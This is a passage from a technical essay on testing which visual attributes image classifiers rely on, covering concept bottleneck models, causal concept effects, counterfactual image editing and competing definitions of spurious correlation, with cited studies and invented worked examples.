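In an invented set of 1,000 harbour photographs, 500 show water, 300 of those also show a boat, and no boat appears without water. One labeller reports "boat" whenever there is water, which is wrong for 200 photographs, or 20%. A second labeller flips a quarter of the correct labels at random, which produces more mistakes, but still reports a boat in 75% of the photographs that have one and only 25% of the others. A detector trained on the second labeller's labels does best by learning what boats look like, and a cutoff halfway between 25% and 75% recovers the correct labels. The first labeller's mistakes are all on photographs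 of water without a boat, so a detector can match those labels perfectly by learning to recognise water, and will then report a boat in every picture of empty sea.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on the labelling error. If c̃(x) is the label that image x received, c\*(x) the true one and f_j(x) the j-th number in the network's embedding, the wrong labels do no harm when

E[(c̃(x) − c\*(x)) · f_j(x)] = 0, for every j

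For an attribute score to measure what its name says, the labels should be correct, or their errors should be unrelated to anything the network represents. Random label flips don't quite meet this condition, because they lower the average label of images with the attribute and raise the average label of images without it. This moves the scores towards the middle, but a cutoff of one half still separates the two groups.

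On the bird photographs, the errors of all three automatic labellers correlated significantly with the network's features, so the problem occurs in photographs as well as drawings. But a weaker correlation doesn't reliably indicate a better labeller. On the drawings, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) and the worst result with the correct rule.

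Tian and colleagues' bottleneck scores attributes with CLIP and has no trained detectors. Any systematic confusion of sea with boats in CLIP therefore also affects the sea score, and more training photographs won't remove it.

### Information leakage

An accurate score can also contain information beyond the attribute it is named for. Suppose the sea score averages 0.80 for fireboats and 0.83 for tugboats, with equal amounts of water in the pictures. Both values correctly indicate sea, but the head can use the small difference to tell the boats apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as information leakage, in which the scores contain information from outside the set of attributes. Leakage is a separate problem from wrong names, since in the drawings even the detectors with 100% attribute accuracy leaked information that the trained head used.

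*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by the accuracy it adds:

Λ = max(accuracy with the model's scores − best possible accuracy with the true attributes, 0)

If the only attributes are hull and sea, and all the fireboats and tugboats have both, the true attributes can't separate the two classes. With equal numbers of each class, the best possible accuracy using them is 50%. A model that reaches 90% has a Λ of 40 points, which must come from something other than the presence of hull and sea.

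Another test replaces the model's attribute scores with the true attribute values. A model that uses attributes as their names suggest should become more accurate, because the replacement corrects its scoring mistakes. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), three kinds of concept bottleneck model improved, but the accuracy of the label-free kind, which learns its scores from CLIP instead of human labels, fell sharply.

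*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of attributes are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will often be inaccurate. On a bird dataset with only 22 attributes, a model limited to them identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 extra unnamed channels identified 73.3%. The second model's training also penalised mistakes it made when given the true attribute values, which encourages the head to use each named score for what it names.

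The largest weights of this leaky model were surprisingly similar to those of the model without extra channels. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both. For two models without extra channels, trained from different random starts, the average was 4.45. Without the penalty, the match fell to 2.01.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to distort the weights. However, Espinosa Zarlenga's model could put the extra information in its unnamed channels. A bottleneck like Tian and colleagues' has only named scores, so any extra information has to go into a named score such as "sea". Its training also includes no such penalty.

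### Swapping detectors and heads

If a score means what its name says, one model's head should work with another model's detectors. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training bottlenecks several times from different random starts and exchanging their parts. Detectors and heads learned together, by minimising

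category loss + λ × attribute loss

where λ sets how strongly the human attribute labels guide the detectors.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes and a λ of 1, swapping hardly mattered. Accuracy went from 70.7% with a model's own head to 70.2% with another's, and the detectors agreed with the human labels 95.7% of the time. The researchers tested weaker supervision only on computer-drawn coloured shapes, in a task with five categories:

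| λ | Accuracy with own head (%) | Accuracy with another model's head (%) | Agreement with true attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

At the lowest λ, each model still classified almost perfectly with its own head, but its scores matched the true attributes only about half the time, which is chance level. Each detector was passing class information to its head through a code specific to that pair. Training one detector with five heads together, each with some scores randomly missing, made such codes harder to maintain. At a λ of 0.1, this training raised accuracy with swapped heads from 26.1% to 48.6%.

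Detectors that do well on average can still give unreliable scores for single images. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model labelled the bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

A swap reveals only mistakes that differ between models. If wings always appear against blue sky in the training photographs, every detector may learn to detect the sky instead, and the heads will remain interchangeable. The test also doesn't help with bottlenecks that share a fixed CLIP model, since their scores are identical. A researcher who suspects that CLIP confuses sea with boats would need scores from a different vision-language model, or photographs of empty sea and of boats on land.

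### The bottleneck and the model it describes

Even if the sea score is perfect, the weights belong to a newly trained head, and the question may be about a different model, such as a hospital's existing classifier. A head trained on correct labels may not reflect that model's mistakes. For example, ImageNet classifiers mistake some fountains for fireboats. The correct label for these photographs is "fountain", so training a new head on them lowers the weight it gives the water jet for fireboat. Training the head on the classifier's own predictions for the same photographs raises that weight, which reveals the mistake.

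Fitting a bottleneck to another model's outputs is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Tapli and colleagues added a distillation term to the usual loss, which raised the bottleneck's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories from 82.3% to 85.5%. The teacher, a linear classifier without a bottleneck, reached 91.3%. They do not settle whether the imitation makes the scores leak.

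Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, use the teacher to choose the attributes. Their candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each embedding with a few patterns out of a large collection, here 8,192. The patterns have no names at first. The method, AnyBottle, then repeats four steps:

1. **Find what is missing.** It predicts the teacher's outputs from the attributes chosen so far and records the remaining error R for every image.
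2. **Look where the models differ.** In the images with the largest errors, it finds regions that matter to the teacher but not to the student, and lists the patterns active there.
3. **Add an attribute.** If c_j holds the scores of pattern j on all images, the method picks the pattern with the largest ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, which is the one most closely related to the remaining error.
4. **Retrain the student** and start again, until the accuracy gap is small enough or progress stops.

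An automated agent names the chosen patterns at the end. On six image datasets, the bottleneck's accuracy ranged from 2.2 points below the teacher's to 1.1 points above it. The bottleneck needed 34 attributes for ten easy ImageNet categories and 447 for skin lesions.

This selection narrows the gap because an attribute is listed only if it helps explain the teacher's behavior. Stammer and colleagues point out that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. That is useful for detecting spurious reliance. But the final head is trained on the correct labels, so its weights are not fitted directly to the teacher's outputs. The image teachers are also new networks, trained for this purpose on top of a fixed encoder. Explaining a classifier already in use would require using it as the teacher.

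Similar accuracy is also weaker evidence than similar answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of the images. In one text experiment, Stammer and colleagues used an existing language model as the teacher and asked it, without further training, whether sentences from medical abstracts stated methods, results and so on. The bottleneck reached 43.8% accuracy, about 16 points more than the teacher, so it can't be a close description of how the teacher answers.

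The names can also be inaccurate. The agent called one pattern "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although the pattern also responded to what look like the handles of chainsaws. A perfect match with the original classifier's outputs would not confirm the names either. If that classifier is linear and there are as many independent attributes as numbers in the embedding, a bottleneck can copy it exactly using random words as attributes.

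Even when the attribute scores are accurate and the bottleneck's outputs match the original model's, the bottleneck can rely on the sea where the original model relies on the hull, as long as the two nearly always appear together. The models' answers will differ only on photographs that show one without the other.

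## Changing the attribute and watching the prediction

Most collections contain few photographs of a fireboat without sea or of sea without a boat, but researchers can make them by editing. For example, they can replace the water around a fireboat with a dry dock, leave the boat unchanged, and check whether the classifier still predicts "fireboat". On the interventionist view, a classifier relies on an attribute if its output changes when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same. The test needs no attribute weights, and researchers run it on the model itself instead of on a bottleneck that imitates it. The watermark experiment on cats and dogs was a test of this kind.

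### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a measure. If an attribute C is either present (1) or absent (0) in an image x, and f(x) is the classifier's output for a category, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over images, and "do" again means that someone sets the attribute. Without the "do", the formula becomes

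E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0]

This compares images that happen to have the attribute with images that lack it. In Goyal and colleagues' example, cars and bicycles usually appear together, so photographs with cars get higher bicycle scores even if the cars don't affect the classifier's output.

The two quantities can be far apart. In this invented set of 1,000 photographs, hulls and sea usually go together, and the model responds strongly to hulls and weakly to sea:

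| Photograph shows | Number of photographs | Model's probability of "fireboat" |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and sea | 450 | 0.90 |
| Hull only | 50 | 0.80 |
| Sea only | 50 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.10 |

The average probability is 0.83 for photographs with sea and 0.17 for those without, a difference of 0.66. If an editor adds sea to every photograph that lacks it, the average over all 1,000 becomes 0.55. If the editor instead removes the sea from every photograph, the average is 0.45. The causal concept effect of sea is therefore only 0.10, and the remaining 0.56 comes from the hulls.

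Keeping "everything else" the same requires deciding whether to change things that depend on the attribute. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), an intervention that makes a person no longer young also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. Similarly, draining a real bay would remove the boat's wake and probably the tugboats. Removing only the water from the image tests whether the model relies on sea. If the edit also removes the wake and tugboats, it measures the model's response to a drained harbour, which doesn't show whether the model relies on sea.

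### Estimates checked against known answers

Goyal and colleagues made their edits with a variational autoencoder, a network in two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder builds an image from a code plus labels for the category and the attribute. They estimated the effect in two ways:

- **From random codes.** The decoder turns each code into two images, one with the attribute and one without, and the estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output.
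- **From edited images.** The encoder finds the code of an existing image, and the decoder rebuilds the image with the attribute label flipped. The estimate compares the classifier's output on the original and on the rebuilt image.

They checked both estimates on images whose attributes they could change exactly. One set showed horizontal or vertical bars, with colour as the attribute. The other showed bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted into some pictures.

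| Images | Share with the attribute in each category | True effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from edited images | Difference without "do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
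| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The difference without "do" was higher than the true effect in every row, while the estimate from random codes was within 0.05 of it. Edited images often gave about half the true effect or less. So even in these simple pictures, a reasonable editing method could make a classifier's strong reliance on an attribute look weak.

The experiments also show that a network can ignore an attribute that correlates strongly with the class. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network learned to ignore colour. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the pasted object, so its true effect was zero. A model that can already recognise a boat may therefore rely little on the sea.

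Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for images without known answers. Changing the category itself, for example turning a 3 into an 8, should have a large effect, and changing a label assigned by coin toss should have none. Their autoencoder passed both checks on coloured digits. They warn that passing does not prove an estimate right, although failing suggests it is badly wrong.

### Noise on the object or on its surroundings

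A simpler intervention needs no image generator. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the object and of 18 attributes in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. The dataset, RIVAL10, has ten broad categories, including ships. If m is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and n is random noise, the two altered images are

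noisy object = x + n · m

noisy background = x + n · (1 − m)

with pixel values cut off at the limits of the normal range. If a model's accuracy is a_fg with noise on the object and a_bg with noise on the background, and ā is the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so models that tolerate noise well can be compared with models that don't. For example, accuracies of 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background give an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

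On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but in many ship photographs the background noise lowered the probability of the right answer more. Vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more sensitive to the object in every category. ResNets trained to resist deliberate tampering with their input had the lowest foreground sensitivity. Importance maps did not show most of these differences, because they overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in all the models.

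This is good evidence that many classifiers use the surroundings of ships, but weaker evidence that they use the sea in particular, because the noise also covers the sky, the shore and other vessels. The noise also obscures the water without removing it. Moayeri and colleagues point to water and coasts based on importance maps, which can highlight bright water whether or not the network uses it.

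### Why a plausible attribute still needs a test

Someone also has to decide which attribute to change. One approach is to look for what a group of photographs that the model got wrong have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise everyday objects and used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group similar photographs with many errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture the model did badly on. Some of the groups were random collections of errors. The researchers then gathered photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general.

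Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 70 were correct, or 51%. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Among descriptions of the algorithms' groups, those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct (60%) than the full set (61%). Three students saw each group, and in 75% of the algorithms' groups at least one gave a different description from the others.

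Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause this problem by selecting for errors. An algorithm could return 20 photographs of fireboats at night, nearly all misclassified, and leave out 200 others that the model got right. "Fireboats at night" would describe the group accurately, even though the model classifies most photographs of fireboats at night correctly. Even when the model does perform badly on the group described, the description doesn't show why. Darkness might be the reason, or night photographs might tend to show the boat from further away, and we could only find out which by changing the lighting.

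### SAIA: an agent that proposes and tests attributes

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated both the proposing and the testing. Their system, SAIA, comes from MIT and uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a classifier and an object, it works in a loop:

1. **Propose.** SAIA can look at the real photographs that score highest for the object. It lists attributes that might explain the scores.
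2. **Experiment.** It writes code that generates new images or edits existing ones, for instance by changing the colour of a suit, and records the classifier's scores. It revises its list until it settles on one conclusion.
3. **Predict.** A separate copy of the language model writes 10 image descriptions that should score high if the conclusion is right and 10 that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first 10 include the attribute. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
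4. **Revise.** If the two sets of scores are too close together, SAIA studies the pictures that went against its prediction and starts again. It stops after ten rounds at most, and usually after two to four.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. The test pictures contradicted this. Pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA switched to the hypothesis that the classifier preferred those.

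To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as scoring birds higher when they are on a beach. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers the object's score by an amount that depends on a setting, α.

The paper explains α inconsistently. Its main text calls α a factor that multiplies the score, in which case a high α would mean weak reliance, but also states that a higher α means stronger reliance. In the appendix, accuracy hardly changes up to an α of 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. So α is almost certainly the share of the score that the model takes away:

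score without the attribute = (1 − α) × object score

When there is no beach, the bird detector would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.08 at an α of 0.9, and to 0.40 at an α of 0.5. One label in the appendix equates an α of 1 with "no discount", which doesn't fit this reading and is probably a mistake.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a method that uses only the highest-scoring photographs, an earlier agent called MAIA that experiments without checking its conclusion on new pictures, and the best of ten MAIA runs. SAIA's conclusions best predicted the models' scores on new pictures, both at an α of 0.9 and at 0.5. That measure somewhat favours SAIA, because its loop runs until a conclusion passes a very similar test. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two conclusions was closer to the planted reliance. When the reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's conclusions over those of the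 alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

Ten further models had two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both were present, such as a bench detector that gives a full score only to wooden benches on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five models. The other five gave a full score if either attribute was present, and SAIA found both in only one. For the detector that gives a full score to any wooden bench or any bench on a beach, SAIA concluded that the model gives higher scores to traditional park benches in natural settings. MAIA did not find both attributes in any of the ten models.

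Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a detector trained for self-driving cars. The table gives average scores for pictures with and without the attribute SAIA identified. The researchers used the real photographs for a later check.

| Model and object | Attribute named by SAIA | Generated pictures, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
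| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |

All the differences have the same direction in real photographs as in generated pictures, so SAIA's findings are not just quirks of the generated ones. But the real photographs show different scenes, not edited versions of the same scene. A pedestrian on a crosswalk is often in full view, while one elsewhere may be half hidden behind a parked car. The gap between 0.49 and 0.07 is therefore a difference without "do" and may greatly overstate the effect of the crosswalk. The generated pictures have a milder form of this problem, because each is made from its own description. Painting the crosswalk out of a picture and leaving the pedestrian in place would give the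 cleanest evidence.

### When an edit changes more than the attribute

Several studies from 2026 examine whether image editors can make such a change. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if it passes four conditions:

V = U · T · (1 − C) · R

U is 1 if the editor returned a usable image, T if the target changed, C if something else changed too, and R if the image has no serious flaws. Each is otherwise 0. A single failure makes V zero. For the fireboat, the editor must remove the sea without changing the boat or leaving a smear where the water met the hull.

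Current image editors often change more than the requested attribute. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the results, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters confirmed the difference between groups but saw less lightening overall, so the percentages may be too high. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, the doctor's coat or the lighter skin could have caused the change.

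An edited image can look realistic and still differ from the original in more than the intended attribute. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, edited retinal scans to show a different stage of an eye disease. One common method adds noise to the original scan and then removes it, guided by a new description. When the researchers chose the method's settings only for realism and a successful edit, trained readers judged that the edited scan came from a different eye more often than from the same eye. Settings chosen to preserve the eye's identity as well did so better, with little loss of realism or editing success.

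An image editor can also change too little. In *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of cosmetic surgery previews, the editor that best preserved people's identity mostly returned the photograph unchanged when asked for a facelift. If a classifier's fireboat score stays the same after an edit meant to remove the sea, the researcher should first check that the sea is gone.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of this check. It outlines the target region and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. This should work well for a tugboat in the background but is less useful for the sea, which surrounds the hull and often shows its reflection.

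Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, check edits without relying on an outline. An edit that changes nothing should return the same image, and reversing an edit should restore the original. They also use separate classifiers to check that the target attribute changed and the others did not. When a general text-driven editor altered the fluid around the lungs, the classifier for sex still gave the patient's original sex for only 68% of the images, compared with 98% for an editor that Xing and colleagues had adapted. But the general editor changed the fluid successfully in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for the adapted one.

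They then used their own editor to look for planted shortcuts. They trained ten networks to detect fluid, with an increasingly strong link between fluid and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Editing the direction changed the diagnosis in 11% of cases for the network without a planted link and in 47% for the one with the strongest. The networks' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so the shortcut did not show up in ordinary performance figures. The method can detect reliance, but imperfect edits could account for part of the 11%. A change rate therefore means little without a comparison, such as the rate for a network known not to use the attribute.

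### Correlations inside the image generator

Image generators also learn from photographs, so they can reproduce the correlation being tested. Goyal and colleagues mention an autoencoder that adds cars when asked for bicycles, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that change a person's hair colour and apparent gender together. If an editor adds a small boat whenever it adds sea, the boat may raise the fireboat score, but the increase will look like an effect of the sea.

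Li and colleagues studied a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, so few pictures showed how the detector responded to a tie without a man. They then varied the share of men in the pictures. SAIA detected the reliance at every share they tried, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. Explicitly requesting a woman wearing a tie would avoid this problem, but only if somebody thinks of gender as a possible cause.

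Labels for the other attributes also help, because they let the generator keep those attributes fixed. They can't account for a common cause that nobody has recorded. Xing and colleagues assume there is no such cause, but acknowledge that real data probably violate this assumption and that it can't be tested with observational data alone.

### Pictures unlike any real photograph

Even a perfect edit can produce a strange picture. A classifier may fail on a fireboat spraying water in the middle of a lawn because its training photographs included nothing similar, rather than because the sea is missing.

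Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their photographs with plain grey, which lowered accuracy, especially for two types of ResNet. They then trained new final layers on the grey-background pictures, but only the transformers reached high accuracy. For the other models, the low accuracy can't be explained entirely by a final layer that wasn't trained on such pictures, but the earlier layers still hadn't been trained on them.

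A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by trying several replacements. If the fireboat score falls when the boat is shown on a lawn, but not when it is shown in a dry dock or on a trailer, the lawn is a more likely cause than the missing sea. Replacing the sea with a different stretch of sea is a useful control, since it involves as much editing but keeps the attribute. Real photographs of fireboats out of the water are another check, although they differ from ordinary ones in other ways too.

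### Averages that hide a reliance

The causal concept effect is an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If removing the sea lowers the fireboat score by 0.3 in half of the photographs and raises it by 0.3 in the other half, the average is zero, even though removing the sea changes the score in every photograph.

Attributes are harder to detect when either one is enough to produce the prediction. Imagine a model that predicts "fireboat" whenever an image contains sea or a water jet, regardless of the boat. Of 100 fireboat photographs, all show sea and 95 also show a jet. Removing the sea changes the prediction in only five of them, an effect of 0.05. Removing the jets changes nothing, because the sea is still there. Tested one at a time, both attributes seem to have little or no effect, but removing them together changes all 100 predictions. SAIA had the same difficulty with models that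 respond to either of two attributes.

Adding the attribute to photographs of other things can reveal effects that don't show up when it is removed from photographs of fireboats. In this example, the model would call any photograph a fireboat once it contained sea. Reporting the effect separately for photographs with and without a water jet also helps, as does removing attributes in pairs. But 28 flagged attributes make 378 pairs, so a researcher would probably start with attributes that often appear together, such as sea and water jets.

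## What makes a reliance spurious

If editing only the water out of fireboat photographs lowers a classifier's output for "fireboat", the classifier relies on the water. This result doesn't settle whether the reliance is a fault, and researchers differ on that question.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause rather than from one thing causing the other. Machine learning papers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal criterion in only 12 of them (4%). More often, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails in new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one that a person would not use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

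Formal definitions vary too. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Every informative attribute meets this condition, even a boat's hull, so someone must first decide which attributes are suspect. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the class, which is almost the opposite condition. Taken literally, this would exclude the sea, because it helps to predict fireboats in most collections.

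Three accounts of spurious reliance are specific enough to apply to photographs. Under the first, a reliance is spurious if the attribute is not part of the object. Under the second, it is spurious if the attribute has no causal effect on the label. Under the third, it is spurious if it causes errors when the association between the attribute and the label changes.

### The attribute is not part of the object

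The first account is that of Singla and Feizi, who count as core only what is always part of the object. It needs no causal theory, and paid workers can apply it. Singla and Feizi began with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each category i and each neuron j in the layer before the output, they computed

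importance(i, j) = average activation of j on images classified as i × w_ij

The researchers kept the five most important neurons per category. For each neuron, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies altered to activate it more strongly. They also saw a definition and sample photographs of the category. Five workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. Of 1,160 neurons for 232 categories, 160 were judged spurious.

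This question is more lenient than the definition because workers only have to judge whether the attribute is part of the object, not whether it always is. Most would probably accept red paint as part of a fireboat, although the definition excludes it.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the procedure to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Of the resulting 5,000 pairs of a category and a neuron, 630 (12.6%) were spurious, and these came from 357 categories. The pairs are the five neurons per category that contribute most, on average, in a single network, not a random sample, so the 12.6% is not the rate at which classifiers rely on spurious attributes. Attributes that matter in only some photographs can be missing. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues point out that the top five neurons for hummingbird missed the bird feeder. The 12.6% also does not measure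 the error rate of a method like Tian and colleagues', which starts from a list of words and flags them by weight.

The same attribute can be core for one category and spurious for another. Flowers are core for daisy and spurious for monarch butterfly. Of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found, 63.8% were core for some other category.

There is good evidence that networks use many of these features. Singla and Feizi added noise to regions of photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. For each category, Wang and colleagues compared the ten test photographs with the strongest spurious features to the ten with the weakest. All 89 networks had 10 to 30% lower accuracy on the second group. The two groups may also differ in other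 ways, so the weaker spurious features may not explain the whole gap.

The networks did worse on 15.7% of the categories when the spurious features were present. Accuracy for "car wheel" was 54.2% lower in the photographs where these features, such as the body of the car, were most prominent. "Car" is an understandable answer when the photograph shows a whole car.

Bell and Wang make a similar objection to the account itself. Their example is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench. The fish is core and the person is spurious because "tench" is on the list of categories and "angler" is not. If the list had "angler" instead of "tench", the person would be core and the fish spurious.

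Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, call the usual definition "a bit vague" and count as core anything that looks like part of the object, even if it isn't always there. If an image generator draws a gymnast with three legs, all three are core. By this definition, a fireboat's red paint is also core, but the sea is still spurious. In a similar example from the paper, a classifier identified a "boatperson" from the water in the background.

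The first account is easy to apply and gives the same result for every model. But it counts reliance on the sea as spurious even if that reliance never causes a mistake.

### The attribute has no causal effect on the label

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, ask what happens to the correct label when the attribute changes. For a label Y that is 1 for fireboats and 0 for everything else, the effect of attribute a is

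effect(a) = P(Y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0))

This resembles the causal concept effect, except that it concerns the label instead of the model's output. An attribute is spurious if it correlates with the label in training but has an effect of zero. Because effects can take any value between −1 and 1, Kumar and colleagues don't need to sort attributes into two groups. They train the classifier to respond to each attribute as strongly as the label does:

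loss = task loss + R · Σ_j E[(f(x) − f(x′_j) − effect_j)²]

Here x′_j is a copy of image x with attribute j changed, and R sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the sea has no effect on the label, but removing it lowers the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.6. The penalty is then 0.3², or 0.09. If removing the hull has an effect of 0.8 on the label and lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, there is no penalty.

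Estimating the effects requires assumptions. Kumar and colleagues prove that it is possible in two situations. In one, the label depends only on the image, as when an annotator sees nothing else, and researchers can produce images with the attribute set. Then

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(Y | x) · P(x | do(a))

Researchers can determine an attribute's effect on the label by setting the attribute in the photographs and working out how annotators would label the results. If the data include every attribute that affects the label, they can instead compare photographs that differ in the attribute but match on the others. If a cause of the label is unrecorded, the effect can be impossible to determine.

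The estimates were tested on attributes whose true effect was zero, or presumably zero for tweets. The columns show how often the attribute agreed with the variable it was correlated with, where 50% means no correlation.

| Data and attribute | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text, all causes recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Artificial text, one cause unrecorded | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
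| Handwritten digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, race of the author | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates are worst when the correlation is strongest, which is when a classifier is most likely to learn the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues reply that rough estimates can be enough. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that training favours the right solution if the estimated effects of the spurious attributes are sufficiently smaller than those of the causal ones. In practice, the method reduced reliance on rotation and race more than any competing method did, but it did not clearly improve accuracy on these two datasets.

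In the digit task, the label depended on the digit and its colour together, so colour had a causal effect, but in ColoredMNIST colour is the standard example of a spurious attribute. So on the second account, whether an attribute is spurious depends on how the labels were assigned, not on the kind of attribute.

### Cause and effect in a photograph

Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for data in which the label causes the image, and photographs may be data of that sort. A vessel in a photograph has water cannons because it is a fireboat. If "label" means what the vessel really is, every visible attribute is an effect of the label rather than a cause, so a test for causes rules out the hull as well as the sea. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that a predictor restricted to the label's causes is then "vacuous", since there are none to use.

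If "label" means what an annotator wrote down after looking at the picture, the picture causes the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the disagreement about the direction of causation as a conversation between two students. One cites the view that the number a writer had in mind causes the handwritten digit. The other replies that most image classifiers learn to imitate annotators, who respond to pixels. They agree that some labels have a different origin, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

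*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a third view, in which hidden facts about the scene cause both the image and the label. This view fits the biopsy, because the tumour causes both the shadow on the X-ray and the laboratory result. It fits an annotator's labels less well, because the annotator can learn those facts only from the image.

For ordinary photographs, the most workable way to decide whether an attribute is causal is to ask whether changing it would change the annotator's label. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) applies this test to images labelled as cats. Removing the cat would make a person drop the label, but changing the background should not. By the same test, a ship's hull affects the label.

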